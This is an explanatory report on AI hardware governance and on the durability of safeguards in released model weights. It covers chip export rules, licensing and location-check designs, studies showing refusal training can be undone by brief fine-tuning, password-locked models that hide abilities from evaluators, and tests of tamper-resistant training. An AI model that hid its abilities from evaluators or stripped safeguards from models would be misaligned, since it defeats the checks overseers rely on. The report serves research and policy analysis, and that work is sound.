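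A company can also use a chip without importing it, by renting time in a data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk that chips will be passed on. American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt from this second requirement.

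The rule measures computing power by adding up the TPP of the chips involved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million, for one data centre or for several linked to work as one. That is about 760 H200s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s add up to 32 million, so a foreign data centre renting a cluster like that to a Chinese company would be well over the threshold. Adding up the chips' TPP also deals with the problem that performance density was meant to solve, at least for chips powerful enough to be covered.

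A data centre operator also needs a licence if it starts renting to such customers after the chips are sold, even though the chips have not changed. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays, are exempt. The same chip may therefore need a licence for one job but not another. This restriction depends on the operator obeying the law and on the government finding out if it doesn't.

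The November rule also removed the export classification for AI model weights. A January 2025 rule had created that classification, which exempted weights anyone could download, but the government never enforced it.

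## Could a chip be built whose limit its owner cannot remove?

A chip maker can already build a chip like this by leaving circuits out or by fusing them off, as Intel did with AVX-512. But a permanent limit applies to every buyer and every job, so a university simulating the climate gets the same slow chip as an army training a language model.

In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security asked for technical solutions that could exempt a chip from export control even if it exceeded the thresholds. The request came with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that dropped the bandwidth test. The agency wanted a more selective limit, one that would let customers use chips freely in small numbers but prevent them from combining large numbers to train the most powerful models.

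The 2024 working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, develops two hardware-enabled mechanisms, the fixed set and the offline licence. Such mechanisms are features built into a chip to verify or restrict how it is used. Later that year, another group proposed a more ambitious design, in which a second processor guards the chip from inside a sealed case.

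### Chips with fast links only to one another

In a fixed set, each chip exchanges data quickly with certain other chips and slowly with everything else, so the chips have to recognise one another. The H100 already has a starting point, because Nvidia fuses secret keys into each chip at manufacture. When two chips connect, each could use its key to prove its identity. If both belonged to the same set, the link would run at full speed. Otherwise, the hardware would hold it to a much lower rate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) traces one proposed rate, less than 1 gigabyte per second, to the government's request.

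The size of the set would limit how much computing power a buyer could easily apply to one job. DeepSeek's training run, which took 57 days on 2,048 H800s, would have taken about 15 months on a set of 256 chips. DeepSeek could have bought eight sets, but data would have passed between them at one-fiftieth the speed of the connections it actually had between servers.

No such chip exists. Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 proposed ways of governing AI hardware and rated how ready each was, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Networking limits built into the chip got the lowest of the four ratings, "speculative". Limiting the size of a cluster from outside the chip got a higher rating, "near-term".

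Ansari also found no published analysis of what the lower rate should be. The rate would have to be low enough to prevent frontier training but high enough for other work that runs on many chips at once, such as scientific simulation. Without that analysis, a regulator who chose 1 gigabyte per second, or any other figure, would be guessing.

The right figure probably also falls over time. DeepSeek's engineers got around a much milder cut in link speed by reducing how much their chips had to communicate, and startups have since trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers linked across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are less than a sixtieth of the size of DeepSeek-V3, so they don't show that the method works at the frontier. But a limit fixed in silicon stays the same for the life of the chip while training methods improve. If firmware sets the limit instead,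 the maker can tighten it later, but an owner who defeats the firmware's protection can loosen it.

### Licences that expire

With offline licensing, a chip runs at full speed only while it has a valid licence. The licence is a small file that the maker or a regulator signs with a secret key. The chip checks the signature and adds a certain amount of computation to its allowance, which runs down as the chip is used. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip drops to 1 percent of its performance until the owner supplies a new licence. The owner can transfer the file to the chip by any means, so the chip doesn't have to be online.

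One percent of an H100's performance is a TPP of about 158, a tenth of the lowest TPP the 2023 thresholds cover for any data-centre chip. At that speed, DeepSeek's 57-day training run would have taken more than 15 years.

Each licence must work on only one chip, and only once. In a detailed design by James Petrie, the chip generates a random number and accepts only a licence made for that number. Each new licence needs a new number, so old licences stop working. This would be an improvement on the mining limiter, which Nvidia undid by releasing a single driver that worked on any RTX 3060 and never expired. In Petrie's design, a licence issued by mistake would allow only a limited amount of work on one chip, but someone who stole the signing key could still issue licences for every chip.

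Petrie proposes spreading the checks across thousands of small blocks on the chip, each controlling circuitry that the chip needs. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. An owner who defeated one block would still have to defeat all the others. Ansari says the disadvantage is that the blocks are physically exposed across the chip and no single barrier protects them.

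Some commercial hardware already uses operating licences (CNAS, 2024). These products are better evidence that licensing works than that it is secure. Few customers of Intel On Demand, for example, had as much reason to break the licence check as a government cut off from advanced chips would.

*FLI Response to BIS* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024) describes a related prototype. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and the startup Mithril Security leased out an AI model using a secure enclave, an area of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot access. The borrower ran the model on its own machine but could not read the weights, and the lender could measure use and switch the model off. The prototype ran on ordinary Intel processors, and Chaudhry and Klein concede that it was too slow and too vulnerable to certain attacks to deploy as it stood. It also controlled only one model,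 while an operating licence would have to control everything the chip does.

### A guard processor in a sealed case

*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It adds a "guarantee processor" to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that reacts to tampering. All instructions and data entering or leaving the chip have to pass through this processor.

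This position lets it enforce many rules. It could count the chip's operations and stop the chip at a set limit, or require an operating licence. It also encrypts and authenticates what the chip sends. It could keep records that let a developer prove how much computing or which data went into a model, without handing over the model.

The enclosure is meant to stop the owner from bypassing the guarantee processor. If its sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its secret keys and can blow fuses that permanently disable the chip. A failed attempt would lose the owner an expensive chip, and a successful one would have to be repeated on each additional chip, so the attack is much harder to share than a driver. A flaw in the guarantee processor's software, however, could affect every chip that uses it. Petrie and colleagues recommend basing it on open-source security designs, which outsiders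 can inspect.

FlexHEG was still only a design when Ansari reviewed it. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version could work, but they warned that early versions might have to compromise on security and that strong physical protection could take several years. All of an H100's traffic with other chips would have to pass through the guarantee processor, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much this would slow the chip.

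| Mechanism | What it does | State of development | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Slows links to chips outside an approved group | Design only | Speculative |
| Expiring licence | Slows or stops a chip without a current licence | Design for AI chips; simpler licences on other products | Requires research and development |
| FlexHEG | Enforces rules through a guard processor in a sealed case | Design only | Requires research and development |
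| Software location check | Estimates where a chip is | Feasible on existing chips | Near-term |

### Knowing where a chip is

The location check in the last row does not limit what a chip can do. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* also distinguishes oversight, which lets a government detect whether someone has moved or misused a chip, from enforcement, which makes the chip less useful to that person.

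A location check can use the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a question that can be answered only with the chip's secret key, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds must come from within 300 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because network congestion can also cause one. The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip.

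Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. That is cheap compared with redesigning a chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that honest owners could also use the check to show that their chips had not gone to a restricted buyer.

A smuggled chip that fails the location check still works at full speed. Brass and Aarne describe a remedy called region locking, which disables functions on a chip that cannot verify its location. That would turn the check into a capability limit and give the owner a strong reason to defeat it.

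Location checks also miss Chinese companies' remote use of chips in other countries. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained about this practice at a hearing on December 3, 2026 (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### Nvidia and Congress in late 2026

Three days before that hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers use to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025, and it covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips by the time of the announcement. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that described the wider compliance programme as a shift from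 Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

The requirement should make it harder for a cloud company to divert chips unnoticed. It will do less about buyers who never intended to comply. Nvidia's announcement also describes no way to slow or disable a missing chip.

According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at the hearing that smugglers were getting computers with the company's chips into China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, but added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government would have to work together.

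Congress was meanwhile considering the Chip Security Act, which would make some form of verification compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad, so that officials could reliably tell whether someone had illegally diverted them (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

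Despite its name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures such as periodic audits at the customer's site. Commerce would choose among these options, and the bill would require only techniques that are already feasible when it becomes law. The bill would therefore help the government find diverted chips without requiring any limit on what they can do. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, sensibly objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, which gives an owner time to hide a violation.

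By early December the bill had not become law, but negotiators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill. On the day of the hearing, Scott signalled support for measures on chip sales to China that committee members wanted in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans to propose a later bill that would go further by requiring advanced chips to have a licence to operate. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. This would bring something close to RAND's expiring licence into law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports the plan from an interview Foster gave to MIT Technology Review.

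### Objections and replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster also has an interest in the bill's success. But Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence a little over two weeks later, which makes it hard to argue that tracking cooperative customers' chips is infeasible. The association's doubts are more persuasive for fixed sets and sealed cases, which nobody has built.

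Security is a more serious problem. Chip makers design AI chips mainly for speed, and many of the features a regulator might want to use were never meant to resist tampering by the owner. For example, the H100 has counters that track its operations and data transfers, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for metering and the weakest against a hostile owner. Secure enclaves have a mixed record too. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in SGX, Intel's best-known version.

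Chaudhry and Klein reply that the government should require stronger enclaves on advanced chips and support outside testing of them. That would help, but testing cannot prove that no flaw remains, and a maker cannot change a chip's circuits after selling it.

They also argue that cost need not be an obstacle, because leading chips already contain security hardware that new mechanisms could use. This is convincing for software location checks and for Petrie's licence blocks, which would take up little space. It is less convincing for a fixed set, whose owner could not replace a failed chip with just any spare, or for FlexHEG, which needs an extra processor and enclosure. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips were in use. In a December 2024 report,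 CNAS recommended publicly funding the research and promising chip makers that new export restrictions would not apply to hardware with approved features.

People fear back doors in chips because hackers or governments could use them. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, publicly argued that chips should not have kill switches because attackers would exploit them. Foreign buyers also have reason to worry about the legitimate holder of the key. If the US government could stop a country's chips by refusing to renew their licences, it would have enormous leverage over that country. Ansari regards this as the main objection to remote disablement.

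Chaudhry and Klein argue that hardware can enforce rules without a back channel that exposes users' data. They may be right, but protecting users' data does not determine who can turn the chip off. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence could require approval from all or most of a chosen group of governments. If all had to approve, any one of them could shut the chips down by refusing to sign, which a majority rule would prevent. Ansari notes that nobody has built such a system or decided what should happen when one signatory fails to respond.

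Ansari doubts that any chip can be completely tamper-proof and proposes a lower standard, that tampering should leave evidence. The proposal follows the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check seals and records at nuclear sites. This could work between countries that agree to inspections, but it would do little about a smuggled chip in a data centre that no inspector can enter. The limit on that chip would have to hold without anyone checking it.

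## Why can the restrictions in released weights be trained away?

Developers can't supervise how released weights are used, and refusals usually don't hold without supervision. Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so an owner can reverse it with very little further training.

### How developers teach a model to refuse

As Casper and colleagues note, models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text from trillions of fragments. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and often answers harmful requests as readily as harmless ones. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to the base version of Meta's Llama 2 model, and 69 percent of its answers were harmful.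 The chat version, which had gone through refusal training, gave almost no harmful answers.

Developers usually teach refusal in two stages. They first show the model example requests with good answers, including refusals, and adjust the weights to make those answers more likely. The model then writes its own answers, people or another model score them, and further training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Both stages change which answers the model tends to give, and it can learn to refuse a question about explosives without losing any of its knowledge of chemistry.

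### The first few words of an answer

A model writes one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the text before it. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the probability of its first fragment, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by reducing only the first of these probabilities. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.0001, the whole answer becomes 5,000 times less likely, even if the model would continue exactly as before after that fragment.

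Qi and colleagues argue that refusal training mostly takes this shortcut, and they call the result "shallow safety alignment". Llama 2's chat version began its responses to 96 percent of the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test how much these openings matter, the researchers gave base models the first words of a refusal and let them continue. The share of harmful answers from Llama 2's base version fell from 69 percent to between 2 and 16 percent, depending on the wording. For the base version of Google's Gemma, it fell from 85 percent to between 1 and 14 percent. These models had no refusal training, but they had been trained on enough ordinary text to continue an apology with something other than instructions.

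The base and chat versions differed most in how they predicted the first few fragments of a harmful answer, and much less after that. Refusal training had therefore barely changed how the model would continue a harmful answer once it had started.

The training method helps explain this. People who write example answers don't start helping with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In the scoring stage, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so scoring does little to change what the model would write after one.

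Developers can train a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2's chat version on artificial examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. When given the start of a harmful answer, the original model continued it in 42 to 57 percent of cases and the retrained model in 3 to 5 percent. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged order of training also helps. Between the 20th and 100th fragments of an unsafe answer, staged training suppressed the text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did.

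Retraining can still undo restrictions that reach further into an answer. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the improved Llama 2 on harmful examples, 55 percent of its answers on the test became harmful, compared with 89 percent for the original.

### Why a little training reverses the change

Fine-tuning changes the same weights as refusal training, and it tends to change the opening of an answer first. The training penalty is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct fragment of text. A fragment with a probability of 0.9 adds a penalty of about 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9. In a model with shallow refusals, the large penalties for a compliant answer come at its opening, so the first adjustments mostly affect the part that refusal training had altered.

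Qi and colleagues observed this pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 2's chat version on harmful examples. The penalties and the resulting adjustments were largest for the first few fragments. Six adjustments of the weights raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5 percent to 88 percent. That is far too little training to teach a model the subjects those answers covered, so most of the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

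In a further test, they fine-tuned the model with a penalty on any large shift in the first five fragments, and only 5 percent of its answers were then harmful. This is good evidence that the opening matters, and a company that lets customers fine-tune models on its own servers could use the same constraint. The constraint doesn't help with released weights, because whoever has the weights chooses the training procedure and can leave it out.

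Other researchers emphasise different causes. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several, including findings that refusals depend on a small share of the weights and that models have "elasticity". On the elasticity account, further training quickly pulls a model back towards its earlier behaviour because there is far more pretraining data than safety data. These explanations are compatible with shallow refusals, since each describes a small change to a model shaped largely by pretraining.

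### Refusals lost by accident

Owners can also weaken refusals without meaning to. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2's chat version on two harmless tasks, summarising conversations and writing database queries. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 25.5 percent after training on summaries and to 14.9 percent after training on database queries. Most of the increase came in the first ten of more than 600 training steps.

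The suggested explanation again involves the openings of responses. Chat models learn to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but fine-tuning examples for a specific job usually start with the answer itself. Fine-tuning has to make large corrections to fix this mismatch, and these may also disturb the openings of refusals.

The hypothesis gets some support from a simple precaution. When the researchers began the fine-tuning more gently, harmful answers stayed below 4 percent for both jobs, and the model learned the jobs just as well. The precaution made almost no difference when the training examples were themselves harmful answers. It may therefore keep a careful business from removing the refusals by accident, but it does little to stop someone who wants to remove them. Such accidents aren't inevitable, since Gemma's chat version kept nearly all its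 refusals after fine-tuning for the same two jobs.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 versions of eight chat models by fine-tuning them on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on general instructions and answers caused most of the increase, while training on maths problems and medical exam questions usually had little effect. Repeating the same training on the same model could change the result by as much as 26 points, so an owner can't assume from one good result that the next version will be safe.

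A model that refuses less may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may distinguish them and answer anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to separate harmful from harmless requests in the original models. They then applied the probes unchanged to the 138 fine-tuned versions. Using the activity at the end of each request, the probes still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 92 percent of the harmful requests.

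The change appeared slightly later, at the last point before the answer begins, where harmful requests had moved closer to harmless ones. In the versions with weakened refusals, the separation between the two had shrunk to a median of 38 percent of its original size, compared with 87 percent in the other versions. This fits Qi and colleagues' account well, because the model chooses its first word at that point.

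The result at the end of the request is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which made them easier to tell apart. On requests from other collections, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84 percent of the original separation. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. And the experiment doesn't directly measure hazardous knowledge, since a model can recognise that a question is harmful without knowing the answer.

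*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about why refusals can be trained away. The researchers took a model that had lost its refusals and, at the start of its answer, replaced the internal state of its final layer with that of the original model. This restored 97 percent of the original preference for refusing words over complying ones. In another test, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples weakened a model's refusals, but ten examples of refusals were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero. Refusals would probably take longer to restore if the model had to relearn what counts as harmful.

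They describe the loss of general ability as mild by comparison, which is fair for one of the two model families they tested. The share of harmful answers from a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 rose from zero to 72 percent, while its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell only from 74 to 71. The Llama 3.1 versions lost about a fifth to a quarter of their MMLU scores. Hossain and colleagues' 10 percent rule uses a different test, but losses this large suggest that the training damaged more than the models' refusals.

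### Models locked with a password

Developers can also suppress an ability instead of training a model to refuse. When further training improves a suppressed model's performance, it is usually hard to tell whether the training uncovered an old ability or taught a new one.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training models to answer as well as they could when a request contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They could measure the hidden ability by including the password. They then tried to recover it without the password, as an evaluator would have to if a model were hiding an ability.

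The hidden abilities were harmless: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining errors in code and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. Most of the locked models had about 7 billion weights, and without the password they typically performed like models with 1 billion.

The abilities came back with very little training. For tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer gives the model less information about what to do. Examples from one subject often restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. A model cannot learn to program from one example, so the training must have reactivated an ability it already had.

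Training did not always restore the models' full performance. On the code-error task, models trained on reference answers never regained the level they reached with the password. This is probably because the reference answers differed from the models' own best work, since training on examples of that work brought performance very close to the full level. Locked models trained on examples from a weaker model ended up better than that model, but often well short of what they could do.

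The researchers also tried rewarding correct answers without supplying examples. This recovered most of the hidden ability in some tasks, but only if the locked model already produced a reasonable answer some of the time. In maths, the answers it gave while imitating the weak model were so poor that there was little to reward.

An owner with expert examples of a dangerous ability could probably undo this kind of suppression with little effort. Someone who has only poor examples and can't tell a good answer from a bad one might recover only part of the ability, though even that could be more than they knew themselves.

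The locks may also have been unusually easy to undo because the researchers added them to finished models. In a separate experiment with very small models, they built the lock in from the start of training, and removing it took two to four times as many examples. They didn't specifically try to make any of their models resist retraining. They had also trained most of the models specifically on the hidden skills, which may have made those skills easier to bring out than naturally hidden ones. The experiments therefore show that simple suppression is easy to undo, but they don't show how well a stronger form would hold up.

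### Filters on the owner's own machine

Developers can release a content filter with a model to back up its refusals, but an owner can leave it off. Casper and colleagues call disabling such a filter "trivial", though they consider filters valuable to release. A business can use one to protect its own customers, for example.

A filter is weaker than Nvidia's mining limiter because the RTX 3060 needed a signed driver, while a model's weights can produce text without a filter and cannot check for one.

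Licence terms can forbid harmful uses, but the US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that they can be hard to enforce. It adds that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal measures such as takedown requests have a better chance of working. Such measures give some control over the biggest models, but much less over one like gpt-oss-120b, which fits on a single large chip.

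### Modified models in circulation

Many people don't need to remove a model's refusals themselves because someone else has already done it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported for the news site Transformer that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed. According to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, the platform listed more than 6,000 models altered by one common method in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

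The figure of 6,500 is a count of labels, so it is only a rough guide to how many models have lost their refusals. Some uploaders may exaggerate, and others may not label their models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which examines the use of such models in cybercrime, describes how hard it is to identify them among the vast number of models on platforms like Hugging Face. The count also doesn't measure how often people use models without refusals.

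Removing refusals has also become easier. Noam Schwartz, the chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the job once took a senior data scientist, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop could now do it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could do the work themselves, but sees a difference between that and distributing finished models to everyone. NiceHash's program similarly gave miners a finished tool, so they didn't have to remove the limit themselves.

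Hugging Face's rules do not clearly cover models without refusals. Its policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Such a model may do these things on request, but its maker did not necessarily design it to.

In early October 2026 the platform removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Other models with similar advertising stayed up, and the company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. Removing restrictions is more dangerous when the model is capable. In September Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12 percent of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful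 request after the researchers had removed its safety restrictions.

People who make or study these models also describe legitimate uses. Schwartz mentioned cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism consortium, said police could use a modified model to simulate possible attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, argues that a few large companies should not decide what everyone else may ask.

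Weidmann also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the Transformer story. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody can check the claim, because the models run on private machines. The evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal for the same reason. NPR cites a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Transformer that the possible benefits do not outweigh the risks.

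Stricter platform rules might not stop the supply of these models. Weidmann told NPR he was working to keep his tool available if platforms such as Hugging Face began removing the models.

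## How well does tamper-resistant training hold up?

Unlike ordinary refusal training, tamper-resistant training tries to keep a model's limits in place when an owner changes its weights. Before release, the developer fine-tunes copies of the model as a hostile owner might, and adjusts the original until that fine-tuning no longer removes the limits.

The main example of tamper-resistant training is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues first published in August 2024. At least five other research groups have since tested it.

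### An attacker inside the training

TAR starts with a model that already has a safeguard, which doesn't have to be hard to remove. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues use a form of unlearning that makes the model's internal activity on hazardous text close to random.

Training then runs in two nested loops. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps to restore the hazardous knowledge. In the outer loop, the developer measures how well the attacked copy handles hazardous text, then adjusts the original weights so that the same kind of attack would leave the model worse at handling such text. The outer loop repeats 750 times, with attacks drawn from a varied collection.

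To find the ideal adjustment, the developer would have to trace how a small change in the original weights affects all 64 steps of the attack. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed shift. If the attack moved one weight from 0.30 to 0.34, the method treats the attack as adding 0.04 wherever that weight started. TAR therefore calculates a correction for the attacked copy and applies it to the original. This is an approximation, since a different starting point would have changed the attack too.

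The procedure looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

Here θ is the model's weights, and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. E is the average over attacks drawn from the training collection. D_TR is a set of hazardous text, and the tamper-resistance loss L_TR falls as the attacked model gets worse at handling that text. D_retain is a set of harmless text, and L_retain rises as the model loses ability on it. The multipliers λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each loss counts. They were 4 and 1 for biosecurity and cybersecurity, and 3 and 1 for chemical security.

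The second term keeps the model useful. It has two parts:

L_retain(θ; D_retain) = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_0(x)‖²]

In this formula, x is a piece of text from D_retain, and E is the average over such pieces. L_LM is the ordinary training penalty for predicting the text badly. h_θ(x) is the model's internal activity when it reads x, a long list of numbers, and h_0(x) is the same list for the model before the two loops began. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared differences between the lists. This sum adds a penalty that grows as the model's activity on harmless text drifts from the original.

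For hazardous knowledge, L_TR is the negative of entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next fragments of text. With four possible fragments, a model that gives each a 25 percent chance has an entropy of 1.39, while one that gives 97 percent to a single fragment and 1 percent to each of the others has an entropy of 0.17. TAR pushes the attacked copy towards an even spread, which amounts to guessing.

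An earlier method tried to maximize the attacker's training loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tested it, the simulated attacker struggled for the first few steps and then recovered quickly. With entropy as the objective instead, the defense eventually made the attacker fail throughout all 64 steps.

### The reported results

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and made a separate version for each of the three WMDP subjects. They attacked the biosecurity version in 26 ways and the others in 24, usually with 500 steps of fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, where random guessing would score 25%. General ability is the MMLU score, excluding subjects related to the restricted one.

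| Subject | WMDP, unprotected model | WMDP, TAR before attack | WMDP, TAR after attack (average) | General ability, unprotected | General ability, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

These results were much better than those of earlier safeguards. After the same attacks, a model protected by Li and colleagues' unlearning method averaged 64.9 percent on biosecurity, most of the way back to the unprotected score.

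Tamper-resistant training lowered general ability by an average of 10.6 points, or between 11 and 19 percent of the original score. An attack that lowered ability this much would probably not count as successful under Hossain and colleagues' 10 percent rule, though they use a harder test. Few developers would accept such a large loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

The average biosecurity score of 35.2 percent also falls in a gap between two groups of results, as no attack left the model scoring between 30 and 43 percent. In 18 of the 26 attacks, the model scored 30 percent or below. In six it scored above 50 percent, including one attack in which it reached 68 percent, almost the unprotected level. Protection was more consistent in the other two subjects, where the highest scores after an attack were 38 and 36 percent.

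TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five kinds of attack, the protected model complied with an average of 63.9 percent of harmful requests, compared with 72.5 percent for the same model with ordinary refusal training. The protected model also scored lower on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, with 6.3 out of 10 compared with 8.1.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

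The claims for TAR became more modest over time. In their September 2024 abstract, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that adversaries could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They reported 28 attacks on the biosecurity model, some as long as 5,000 steps. In the final version, from February 2025, they claimed resistance to "hundreds" of steps and reported 26 attacks. They also assumed a weaker attacker, with a budget of about 500 steps instead of 1,000 to 5,000.

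The new tests were not easier in every respect. After the attacks, two simple safeguards averaged 60 and 57 percent on biosecurity in the September version and about 66 percent each in the final one.

In December 2024, between the two versions, Qi, Wei and colleagues released an independent re-examination, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They tested TAR's biosecurity model and another defence, RepNoise, mostly against the kinds of attackers each defence was meant to stop. Three of the researchers had also worked on the study of shallow refusals.

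Their simplest test was to repeat the original experiments. A number called the seed determines the random choices in fine-tuning, such as the order in which the model sees the examples. They ran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, using the original code and changing only the seed. In the original report, two had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45 percent. Those results were within the range of the new ones, but for each attack, the most successful of the five runs raised the score above 60 percent, close to the unprotected model's. RepNoise also failed in some repeats of its original tests.

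An attacker can run the same fine-tuning several times and keep the best result, so a safeguard's worst case matters more than its average. If an attack works one time in five, five independent attempts have about a 67 percent chance of at least one success. At 500 steps each, they take 2,500 steps in total. A safeguard that usually survives hundreds of steps may therefore fail against an owner who can run thousands, even if no single attempt is longer than 500.

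Qi and colleagues also found that small changes to the fine-tuning could make an attack succeed much more consistently. They suspect TAR worked largely by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable. If so, it had much the same weakness as the earlier method, which Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to improve on by using entropy. The model's biosecurity score also recovered after training on text that should not have taught it anything hazardous, so it had probably kept much of its hazardous knowledge.

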